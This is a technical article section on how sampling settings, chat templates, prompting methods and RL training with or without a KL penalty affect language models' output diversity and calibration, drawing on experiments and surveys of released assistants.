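Using more teachers does not necessarily raise the entropy of a student's responses. Nine teachers could raise it by as much as ln 9, or 2.2 nats, but only if all nine answer the same prompts. In recipes that combine RL-trained specialists, each specialist may supply the examples for its own subject. The student would then learn from one teacher on any given prompt, and could inherit the full effect of that teacher's RL.

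## Experiments on temperature, sampling limits and prompts

Two people can sample the same assistant and measure very different amounts of diversity, because the text depends on more than the model's weights. The operator places the user's message in a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Many operators also add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that app users don't normally see. From all of this, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then applies a temperature, may discard the least likely tokens, and draws one of the rest. Many models also write hidden reasoning before the visible answer. An operator can change these steps without retraining the model, so measured diversity can change while the training penalty, β, stays the same.

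### How temperature imitates a reward

If token $i$ has probability $p_i$, then at a temperature of $T$ the software draws it with probability

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

| Temperature | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.783, 0.196, 0.022 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.473, 0.334, 0.193 | 1.04 |

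When an answer is one token long, lowering the temperature $T$ below 1 raises the model's probabilities $p_i$ to a power greater than 1, as a typicality bonus in the reward does. This has exactly the same effect as another round of penalized RL with a reward of $\ln p_i$ and a β of $T/(1-T)$, which is 1 at a temperature of 0.5. If the original reference policy was uniform, sampling at 0.5 also gives the same output distribution as halving the original β.

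The match does not hold for longer responses. A reward changes the probabilities of whole responses, but temperature sharpens the distribution for each token regardless of what can follow it. Suppose a response starts with A 60 percent of the time and with B 40 percent. Ten equally likely endings can follow A, but only one can follow B. Each response that starts with A has a probability of 6 percent, so the most likely complete response is the one that starts with B, at 40 percent.

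| | Starts with A | Starts with B | Entropy of whole responses (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharpening | 0.600 | 0.400 | 2.06 |
| Temperature of 0.5 applied to whole responses | 0.184 | 0.816 | 0.90 |
| Temperature of 0.5 applied to each token | 0.692 | 0.308 | 2.21 |

Real software applies temperature one token at a time. In this example, lowering the temperature that way favors A and makes whole responses slightly more varied. The example is contrived, and a lower temperature usually makes responses more alike, but no single rule converts a temperature into a β for every prompt.

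### Truncation

Operators can also exclude unlikely tokens from sampling. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual rules. Top-k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most likely, until their total probability passes $p$. Min-p drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. In the three-token example, a top-p of 0.8 removes the third token and lowers entropy from 0.90 to 0.64 nats.

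Truncation can make a moderately concentrated model look completely collapsed. If two answers have probabilities of 0.96 and 0.04, sampling with a top-p of 0.95 only ever returns the first. With an even reference policy and a reward gap of 1, those probabilities correspond to a β of about 0.31. An observer who saw a thousand identical answers would instead suspect a β close to zero.

Troshin and colleagues sampled 25 answers per mathematics problem from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, and measured how much the wording varied among the correct answers. Higher temperatures reduced accuracy, and different truncation rules gave much the same trade-off between accuracy and variety. Many errors began at a few sensitive positions, such as where the model writes the result of a calculation. The team trained a small classifier to recognize these positions, then took the most likely token there and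 sampled freely elsewhere. This gave a better trade-off, especially at high temperatures, without changing the model's weights.

### What current APIs allow

When janus tested text-davinci-002 in 2022, users of OpenAI's API could choose the temperature, read token probabilities and write the start of the model's reply. The leading models now allow much less:

| Model | Can users change the temperature? | Can users turn reasoning off? |
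|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | Yes, except at the two highest effort settings |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Yes |

In its guide *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature, top-p and token probability settings unless they have turned reasoning off. When the API returns token probabilities, it gives them for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position.

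Anthropic has returned an error for non-default sampling settings on its Opus models since Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. Fable 5.2 also rejects requests that supply the start of the reply, so nobody can repeat janus's random-integer test on it in the original form. Some older Claude models still accept other temperatures, but Anthropic is gradually retiring them. Its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list November 30, 2026 as the retirement date for one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

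A fixed temperature removes one unknown, but it also prevents an observer from testing how the output would change at another temperature. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, that earlier model accepts only a temperature of 1 and a top-p of at least 0.99 on Amazon's cloud service. If Anthropic uses similar defaults for its own API, repeated samples come from an almost unaltered distribution.

Hidden reasoning is harder to deal with because the software samples it too, so the visible answer depends on a choice the observer never saw. Anthropic's API returns reasoning before the visible answer and, on Opus 5, leaves the reasoning text empty by default. Suppose a model's reasoning settles on A half the time and B the other half, and the model then writes the chosen answer with probability 0.99. The entropy at the answer token is only 0.06 nats, but the entropy of the answer across many runs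 is 0.69 nats. Token probabilities for the visible text alone would make this model look collapsed, even though its answers are evenly split.

A text watermark adds a step to sampling. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that when several words would do, a secret key and the few preceding words settle which one the model uses. Anthropic found no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal tests, but those tests measured text quality, and repeated answers to one prompt might behave differently. The answers all begin from the same words under the same key, so their early choices could agree more often than independent draws would. This is a conjecture, but anyone comparing a watermarked model with an older unmarked one should check it.

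### Entropy from a partial list

An API that returns only the likeliest tokens still puts limits on entropy. Suppose it lists $k$ probabilities, from $p_1$ down to $p_k$, and a total probability of $m$ is missing. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and $H_{\text{list}}$ is the sum of $-p_i \ln p_i$ over the listed ones, then

$$H_{\text{list}} + m\ln\frac{1}{p_k} \;\le\; H \;\le\; H_{\text{list}} + m\ln\frac{V-k}{m}.$$

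The lower limit holds because no unlisted token can be more probable than the last one on the list. The upper limit assumes that the missing probability is spread evenly over all the unlisted tokens.

Suppose the API returns five tokens with probabilities of 0.50, 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. They contribute 1.20 nats of entropy, and the tokens not returned share the remaining 0.10 of probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the true entropy is between 1.52 and 2.58 nats. A longer list narrows this range. If the API returns 20 tokens that cover 99 percent of the probability, and the least likely of them has a probability of 0.001, the upper and lower limits are only 0.09 nats apart.

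The limits are therefore tight for a concentrated model and loose for a varied one, so it is easier to show that an assistant's entropy is low than to show how far it fell from the base model's entropy. An observer also has to know whether the listed probabilities are from before or after the software applied the temperature.

When only sampled text is available, an entropy calculated from the frequencies of $n$ answers can't exceed $\ln n$, which is 2.77 nats for 16 samples. An estimate from 16 samples therefore can't reach the 4.62 nats of a uniform distribution over janus's 101 integers.

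### Chat templates

The format of the prompt can affect output diversity as much as a stage of training. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five small instruction-tuned models the same instructions with and without their chat templates, on nine tasks that included answering questions, completing stories and recommending books. They sampled at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. Output was more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. The table shows the average distance in meaning between ten completions of the same short-story prompt from the ROCStory dataset.

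| Model | With template | Instruction only |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 0.392 | 0.555 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.260 | 0.372 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.211 | 0.467 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.192 | 0.385 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.176 | 0.374 |

For three of the models, the template cut diversity by half or more. Phi was the second most varied model with its template and the least varied without it, so any ranking of these models' penalties by their diversity would have depended on the prompt format. Tulu-3-8B-SFT had been through SFT but no preference training or RL, so its template can't have triggered a habit learned from its own developer's RL.

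Yun and colleagues tested formats between the full chat template and the bare instruction to find out why the template reduced diversity. Replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones increased diversity only a little. Plain labels for the user and the assistant still left the output much less varied than the bare instruction did. Choosing at random from several chat templates didn't help much either, probably because they all present the text as a conversation between two speakers. The team also found lower token entropy with the template across the first 50 tokens of responses to 128 instructions.

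Some of the extra variety came with a loss of quality. In a separate experiment, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on chat-formatted examples. Without the template, its score fell from 39 to 24 percent on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and from 31 to 16 percent on an instruction-following test, but rose from 16 to 30 percent on the HumanEval programming test. A bare instruction may lead some models to continue the text as a base model would, which produces variety that a user wouldn't want.

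The top-p setting could also have enlarged the measured gap. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.92 with the template and 0.85 without it, a top-p of 0.9 leaves one possible token in the first case and at least two in the second. The token-entropy result suggests that truncation doesn't fully explain the gap.

The format of the training examples also affects diversity. When Yun and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on instructions without chat markers, its answers to factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset scored 0.72 for diversity, compared with 0.50 for the version trained and tested with a chat template. The difference was much smaller on story completion, at 0.40 against 0.36. Two developers who format the same examples differently could therefore release models with different amounts of variety, even without RL.

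### Asking for variety

Yun and colleagues added a request to be creative to the template. This usually increased diversity, but mostly not to the level of the bare instruction. On one story task, diversity rose from 0.198 to 0.226, compared with 0.356 for the bare instruction. The effect was inconsistent across tasks, with travel recommendations becoming more varied than they were without the template while the entropy of book recommendations fell by more than half.

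Zhang and colleagues, who attribute mode collapse partly to raters' preference for familiar text, proposed a prompting method they call verbalized sampling, which needs no further training. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then draws one according to those probabilities. A request for one joke and a request for five are different prompts, each with its own distribution over responses. Even if the model always gives the same joke when asked for one, its most likely response when asked for five may be a list of five different jokes.

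Asking for the probabilities may add little to asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two prompts on simple questions with many valid answers. The table shows the share of valid answers covered when a model could give up to 50 answers.

| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| All answers, with probabilities | 89.8% | 84.3% |
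| All answers, requested in a system prompt | 72.0% | 68.1% |
| All answers, with probabilities, requested in a system prompt | 79.2% | 68.6% |

The last row uses the original wording for verbalized sampling. Asking for probabilities helped Llama but either hurt GPT-4o or made little difference to it. Coverage was 11 to 22 percentage points lower in the system-prompt versions, though some of that may be due to wording rather than position. When the models could give up to 1,000 answers, every version covered more than 90 percent. The answers were therefore already available in the weights, and the form of the request largely determined how many appeared early in the list.

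However, a varied list doesn't prove that the penalty was strong, because a model can avoid repeating earlier items in the same list but can't avoid repeating answers from separate conversations. The probabilities it writes beside its answers are also generated text, and may not match how often it would give each answer.

Other methods get variety from elsewhere. String Seed of Thought, one of several that *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists, has the model use a random string as its source of randomness. That paper also proposes its own method, MoDA, which uses RL to tie different kinds of answer to special mode tokens. *PRISM* (2026), unrelated to the prompt set of the same name, also gives operators a control for reaching different correct answers. An outsider without access to such a control could easily conclude that a model can't vary its answers when it can.

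### Whether a higher temperature restores diversity

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, tested whether raising the temperature restores diversity to a model that training has narrowed. They separately measured precision and recall, two quantities that entropy combines. Precision is the share of a model's outputs that are plausible under a target distribution, such as text written by people. Recall is the share of that target distribution that the outputs cover. Random strings of tokens have high entropy, but their precision and recall are close to zero.

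The team's theoretical argument depends on how few tokens are acceptable at most points in a text. In CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, they estimated that the tokens holding 90 percent of the probability made up 0.03 percent of the vocabulary. A model gives every other token some small probability, and a higher temperature raises all of these small probabilities together.

Suppose 20 tokens out of 100,000 are acceptable and share 99 percent of the probability equally, while the other tokens share the remaining 1 percent equally. At a temperature of 1, a 50-token response has a 61 percent chance of containing only acceptable tokens. At 1.2, the unacceptable tokens hold about 8 percent of the probability at each position, and the chance falls to about 1 percent. At 2, the unacceptable tokens hold 88 percent of the probability at each position.

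Verine and colleagues found that raising the temperature in a toy multiplication task first increased recall and then reduced it to zero. On story writing and CodeContests, recall rose little or not at all before it fell. Lower temperatures generally improved precision. The exception was a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained by RL on feedback from running its code, where temperature had no effect on precision. This might mean the policy was very concentrated, but one model is too few to tell.

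These experiments are indirect evidence about the diversity that RL removed, because they didn't compare the same model's recall before and after RL. On CodeContests, the team measured recall as the gain in solved problems from one attempt to 100, which depends on the model's ability as well as the variety of its attempts.

The formula for temperature supports the same conclusion. No finite temperature changes how tokens rank by probability, so if training has made a once-common answer the rarer one, changing the temperature can't reverse that. Even if training has kept the ranking, restoring the earlier probabilities can require an impractically high temperature. For example, turning probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 into 0.75 and 0.25 requires a temperature of about 6.3, which would also fill longer responses with nonsense.

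Verine and colleagues had more success changing the training loss. They fine-tuned Olmo-1B, a small open model, on the same stories with several losses and sampled each version at a temperature of 1. The standard loss gave a recall of 8.9 percent. A loss that favors tokens to which the model already assigns high probability gave 0.2 percent, and one they designed to favor coverage gave 12.6 percent with almost the same precision as the standard loss. None of these runs used RL or a KL penalty.

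### Controls for a fair measurement

Anyone comparing the diversity of assistants' outputs should use the API rather than a chat app, leave out the system prompt where possible, and try each instruction in several formats, including a bare one if the API allows it. They also need to test several temperatures, because which of two models is more diverse can depend on the temperature. Suppose one model gives a common answer a probability of 0.9 and ten others 0.01 each, while a second gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. At a temperature of 1, the second model has the higher entropy, 0.61 nats against 0.56. At a temperature of 2, the first has the higher entropy, 1.87 nats against 0.67.

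The number of samples needed depends on how rare an answer the observer wants to detect. An answer with a probability of 1 percent has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 100 samples, and about 300 samples are needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The comparison should measure variety in both wording and meaning, since training can increase one while reducing the other. It should also check quality, so that errors don't count as useful variety.

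An observer can run all of these experiments on an open-weight model and read its full token distribution. Nobody outside the companies that run Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra can vary the temperature or switch off the reasoning in those models, and API users can't rule out instructions or filters that the companies add on their own servers.

Even perfect control over prompts, temperature and other generation settings would not separate the effect of the KL penalty from the effects of the rest of training. Narrow SFT data, DPO, patterns learned from a teacher model, the scale of the reward, an entropy bonus and the length of the RL run all affect the same weights.

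## Calibration as evidence

An observer can use an answer key to check whether a model's confidence in its factual answers was justified. A set of jokes has no correct amount of variety, so an observer who finds little must compare the model with its base model to show that training removed any. Lost calibration might therefore reveal more about training than lost diversity does.

### Measuring confidence against the truth

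The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, then compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $b$. Suppose a model is 90 percent confident in 50 answers and gets 40 right, and is 60 percent confident in another 50 and gets 30 right. The first bin is off by 0.1 and the second by nothing, so the ECE is 0.05.

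ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If the model had got all 50 of the first group right, it would have been underconfident and its ECE would still be 0.05. A model can also have an ECE of zero when its confidence is uninformative, for example if it is 70 percent confident in every answer and right 70 percent of the time. A model that is always 100 percent confident has an ECE equal to its error rate.

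Researchers read confidence from a model in three ways, which can give different results:

- Token probabilities work best when one token is the whole answer, as in a multiple-choice test. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large base models were well calibrated if the prompt listed the options with letters. Without such a list, a model may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington".
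- Repeated sampling takes the share of responses that agree on one answer, however they word it.
- The model can also state a confidence in words, such as "80 percent", which need not match the other two.

Confidence estimates based on few samples tend to be too high. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one will make up 62 percent of ten samples on average, and 56 percent of fifty. The model would look overconfident even if each answer were right half the time.

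### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known case of lost calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested the model on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and plotted the probability the model gave to answer options against how often options with that probability were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained model. The two versions scored about the same on multiple-choice questions from a separate set of exams, which suggests that post-training changed the model's confidence more than its knowledge.

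OpenAI attributed GPT-4's loss of calibration to post-training and didn't break it down by stage. Two later papers, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), reprint the plots with captions that describe them as before and after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 did go through RLHF, but the plots don't isolate its effect, let alone the effect of a weak KL penalty. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* also interprets the lost calibration as a tradeoff for fewer invented facts, which a developer might willingly accept however strong the KL penalty was.

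Differences in calibration between assistants are also hard to interpret. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55 percent of the time at a similar probability. GPT-4 may have done better because it knew more medicine, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI regularized GPT-3.5 less.

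### What a temperature repair implies

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic also tested a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. It at first looked very poorly calibrated, but a single higher temperature, 2.5, largely fixed this on three different evaluations.

Temperature divides the log-odds between two answers by a constant. If a single temperature corrects the whole calibration curve, training must have multiplied the log-odds by roughly that temperature. When the RLHF model assigns 99 percent to an answer, the justified confidence would then be about 86 percent, and when it assigns 90 percent, about 71 percent. The order of the answers is unchanged, so the model's probabilities still contain information about which answers are more likely to be right.

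A single temperature cannot correct every kind of overconfidence. If training added 2 to the log-odds of whichever of two answers the model already favored, a justified 60 percent on a hard question would become 92 percent, and a justified 95 percent on an easy one would become 99.3 percent. Restoring the original probabilities would take a temperature of 5.9 for the hard question and 1.7 for the easy one. At a temperature of 2.5, the model would still be overconfident on the hard question (72 percent) and would become underconfident on the easy one (88 percent).

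The repair therefore points to a general sharpening, as if a calibrated model were sampled at a temperature of 0.4. Typicality bias in the reward can cause this. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, if the options earn the same reward apart from the bonus for familiar text, an exponent of 2.5 (1/0.4) means the bonus weight α is 1.5 times β. An α of 0.15 with a β of 0.1 fits this ratio, as does an α of 0.0015 with a β of 0.001.

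Kadavath and colleagues presented this as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive RL might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) found a similar pattern in five more recent open models, whose confidence stayed near zero where accuracy was low, then jumped to nearly one above some threshold. Developers can also fit a temperature to questions with known answers. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) describes this standard method. If developers did this before release, good calibration would be evidence of the temperature adjustment, not of a strong penalty.

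Raising the temperature has less effect on confident wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that models still preferred emphatic phrases to hedges at the maximum temperature. An open reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored plain answers at 4.03, emphatic ones at 0.82 and hedged ones at −1.86. Even with a β of 1, optimizing that reward would multiply the reference policy's odds of a plain answer over a hedged one by about 360. An assistant that never hedges could therefore have been trained with a very strong KL penalty.

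### Entropy collapse and overconfidence

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked most closely at whether calibration and entropy fall together, in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 math problems with GRPO and no KL penalty. To vary entropy, they set the coefficient of an entropy bonus to −0.001, 0, 0.001 or 0.002, where the negative value pushes entropy down. They then compared the average log-probability per token of right and wrong responses.

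Before training, correct responses generally had higher probabilities than incorrect ones. After ordinary GRPO, both probabilities had risen and the gap between them had narrowed. The run with the negative coefficient was the most overconfident, followed by the runs at 0, 0.001 and 0.002. The runs ranked in the same order for entropy collapse. Since β was zero in every run, differences in the penalty can't explain the differences in calibration.

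Part of this link is true by definition. The average log-probability of the tokens a model samples is the negative of its token entropy, so if entropy falls, the probabilities of its responses must rise overall. The narrowing gap between right and wrong responses is more informative, but log-probabilities can't exceed zero, which leaves little room for a gap in a collapsed model. One of Jin and colleagues' ordinary runs ended with an entropy of 0.018 nats. If half of such a model's responses were right and all were equally long, the average log-probability of right responses could exceed that of wrong ones by at most 0.036 nats per token. Jin and colleagues did not calculate ECE, so their result shows that the gap narrowed, but not how far confidence exceeded accuracy.

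In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B using GRPO, with and without a KL penalty, and measured its expected calibration error (ECE). They used the share of ten samples that agreed as the model's confidence. They also trained versions that learned only from above-average responses or only from below-average ones. The base model's ECE was about 0.10.

| Responses used in training | KL penalty | Accuracy on MATH | ECE |
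|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 61% | 0.210 |
| All | Yes | 51% | 0.125 |
| Above average only | No | 50% | 0.190 |
| Above average only | Yes | 45% | 0.142 |
| Below average only | No | 29% | 0.242 |
| Below average only | Yes | 40% | 0.171 |

The penalty lowered ECE in all three comparisons, which is the best support here for treating poor calibration as a sign of weak regularization. In the ordinary run, the penalty also lowered accuracy by ten points.

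Unlike the others, the highest ECE in the table comes from underconfidence. Training on below-average responses alone produced a model with little agreement even on its right answers. Jin and colleagues found that the same kind of training left entropy high, at 0.88 nats. Poor calibration therefore does not always mean concentrated output, and an observer would need to know whether the model was over- or underconfident.

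### Calibration over meanings

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues extended the question to open-ended answers. They sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two of factual questions.

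Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small ones did about as well as large ones. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the pretraining loss. Suppose a model is 70 percent confident on a group of two-answer questions and right on 60 percent of them. Lowering its confidence to 60 percent would reduce its average loss from 0.696 to 0.673 nats, and pretraining should lead to such an easy improvement. However, the model can make this change only if it can predict which answer it will reach before it starts writing.

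Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually overconfident, but this could happen without RL. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base and SFT versions were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was much worse. Even base models became miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned before answering. On school mathematics problems, a base model's most common answer was almost always right, but many of its samples gave other answers, so it was underconfident. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on those problems and overconfident on harder ones.

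The evidence on how SFT affects calibration is mixed. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, which had already been through RL, with SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same data. SFT cut its average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO made its confidence less reliable. But *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that two reasoning models trained only with SFT had ECEs on trivia questions that were 0.073 and 0.015 higher than those of their non-reasoning counterparts. The ECE of a model trained only with RL was 0.042 higher than its counterpart's, and models trained with SFT followed by RL were better calibrated than their counterparts.

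Differences in training data may explain the disagreement. Xie and colleagues' training data covered the same tasks they later tested, and for the open-ended tasks they used the model's own correct responses. SFT on another model's reasoning may teach the student model to reproduce confident answers without the knowledge behind them. SFT can change calibration as much as RL does, in either direction.

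### Rewarding calibrated confidence

An ordinary correctness reward gives the same score to a lucky guess and a well-founded answer. As *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out, nothing in that objective discourages a confident error. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward to see whether RL would then preserve calibration. Their model gives an answer and a stated confidence $q$, and earns

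$$r = a - (q-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, claiming 100 percent earns 0.20 on average and claiming 60 percent earns 0.36. An honest claim earns the square of the chance of being right, so the model also gains by choosing the likeliest answer. A logarithmic penalty would not guarantee this. For an answer with a 10 percent chance, an honest claim would earn −0.23, while a deliberately wrong answer with a claim of zero would earn 0.

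Qwen2.5-7B was trained with each reward on a version of HotpotQA. The dataset's questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and some of the necessary paragraphs were removed before training. Neither run had a KL penalty.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other tests | ECE on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
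| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibrated reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Both runs set β to zero, but ECE on HotpotQA was 0.37 under one reward and 0.03 under the other. Anyone estimating the penalty from stated confidence would have guessed that it was much stronger in the second run. The second reward's calibration advantage was smaller on other tests, and *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a newer method matches or beats that reward on unfamiliar questions.

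The first run's ECE equals its error rate on both sets of tests, so its stated confidence was nearly 100 percent almost every time and was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities of its answer tokens were about as overconfident, with an ECE of 0.36, but they still ranked a right answer above a wrong one 72 percent of the time. The same model can therefore look quite different depending on whether an observer uses its stated confidence or its token probabilities.

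A model can also state well-calibrated confidence when its outputs have completely collapsed. The calibrated reward is highest when the model gives its most likely answer, with the same accurate confidence percentage, each time it is asked a given question. Such a model would have zero entropy on every question and an overall ECE of zero.

### Answering and abstaining

Calibration is also separate from a model's willingness to say that it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses wrong instead of declining to answer, on questions it can't answer correctly. This rate doesn't measure how accurate the model's probabilities are.

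Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 80 percent confident on 50 questions and 30 percent confident on another 50. If it answers every question, it gets 45 wrong and never abstains, so its guessing rate is 100 percent. If it answers only when it is more than 50 percent confident, it gets 10 wrong and abstains on 50, so its guessing rate falls to 17 percent. Its probabilities and ECE on the full set of questions are the same in both cases.

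Developers can change how confident a model must be before it guesses by changing the reward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing is worthwhile even with a 10 percent chance of being right. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50 percent. A high guessing rate may therefore reflect what the developer rewarded, whatever the value of β.

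### What calibration adds to entropy

When a model has fully collapsed, its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its error rate, so calibration measured from its probabilities gives no information beyond accuracy. Calibration is more informative when some uncertainty remains. Two models that each put 90 percent on one answer and 10 percent on another have the same entropy, but if the first is right 90 percent of the time and the second 60 percent, their ECEs are 0 and 0.3. The second model is overconfident, which could be due to a weak penalty, typicality bias, DPO or unsuitable SFT data.

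Good calibration also doesn't show that the penalty was strong. RL without a penalty can raise confidence and accuracy together and leave the model as well calibrated as it was before RL.

Observers should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. In the earlier example, low entropy doubled the odds that training had no KL penalty, which raised an observer's probability from 50 to 67 percent. Doubling the odds again for overconfidence would raise it to 80 percent. If the overconfidence is only another effect of the low entropy, the probability should stay at 67 percent.

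An advantage of calibration is that it doesn't require the base model for comparison. Base models are usually well calibrated on short factual answers, so marked overconfidence on such answers is good evidence that some later stage of training distorted the model's probabilities. Low entropy can't show this by itself, because a model that knows the answers should have low entropy. However, the calibration test works only when the model answers without reasoning first, and Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra don't let users turn reasoning off.

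## Surveys of creative range in released assistants

Surveys give many released assistants the same prompts and measure how much the responses vary. These surveys are the best evidence that current assistants have a narrow creative range, but researchers who don't know the training recipes can't hold one part of training fixed while varying another.

### Stories from three OpenAI models

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models. The prompts varied the author's education, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation, as well as the genre and audience. A topic-analysis program grouped stories with similar vocabulary. It found no coherent topic in most stories from davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003, but many repeated topics in those from gpt-3.5-turbo, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. That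 model repeatedly used names such as Amara, whatever author the prompt described.

Hamilton suspected that "overalignment" caused the repetition. According to the OpenAI documentation Hamilton used, davinci-instruct-beta had only instruction tuning, text-davinci-003 added RLHF, and gpt-3.5-turbo added further fine-tuning for conversation. If that is right, the repetition became obvious after the conversational fine-tuning, not when OpenAI introduced RLHF. Hamilton does not report β or KL distance for any of the models. OpenAI also served gpt-3.5-turbo in a chat format, which can reduce variety by itself.

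### Repetition within and between models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known recent survey, *Artificial Hivemind*. They chose 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, such as one for a metaphor about time, and sampled 50 responses to each from more than 70 models at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They scored the similarity of responses with text embeddings, on a scale where responses to unrelated prompts score between 0.1 and 0.2 and identical responses score 1.

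For the 25 models reported in detail, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between two different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose descriptions of an iPhone case shared whole phrases.

These scores look less extreme beside a better baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Such pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lower end of the range between models. Between 20 and 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the team identified different ideas. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues compared exceeded 0.8 two to three times as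 often, so some excess similarity remains.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, so the newer models were no more varied by this measure. Of 750 metaphors about time, 80.5 percent compared it to a river. The models may only have been reproducing a human habit, because people have made this comparison since antiquity. The researchers tried to collect human responses for comparison but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

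In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided embeddings by asking for one-word answers, and used human data from before chatbots existed. The study gave 105 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 96 requests of the form "Name a tree", eight times each. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95 percent of the time. When asked simply to pick a word, they answered "serendipity" 46 percent of the time.

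For 20 of the categories, psychologists had recorded people's first answers. The most common answer made up an average of 36 percent of human responses and 69 percent of the models' responses. For trees, only 31 percent of people said oak. The comparison is approximate because the human data come from US undergraduates around 2004, who listed many examples instead of giving one. A broader group would probably have varied more, which would widen the gap.

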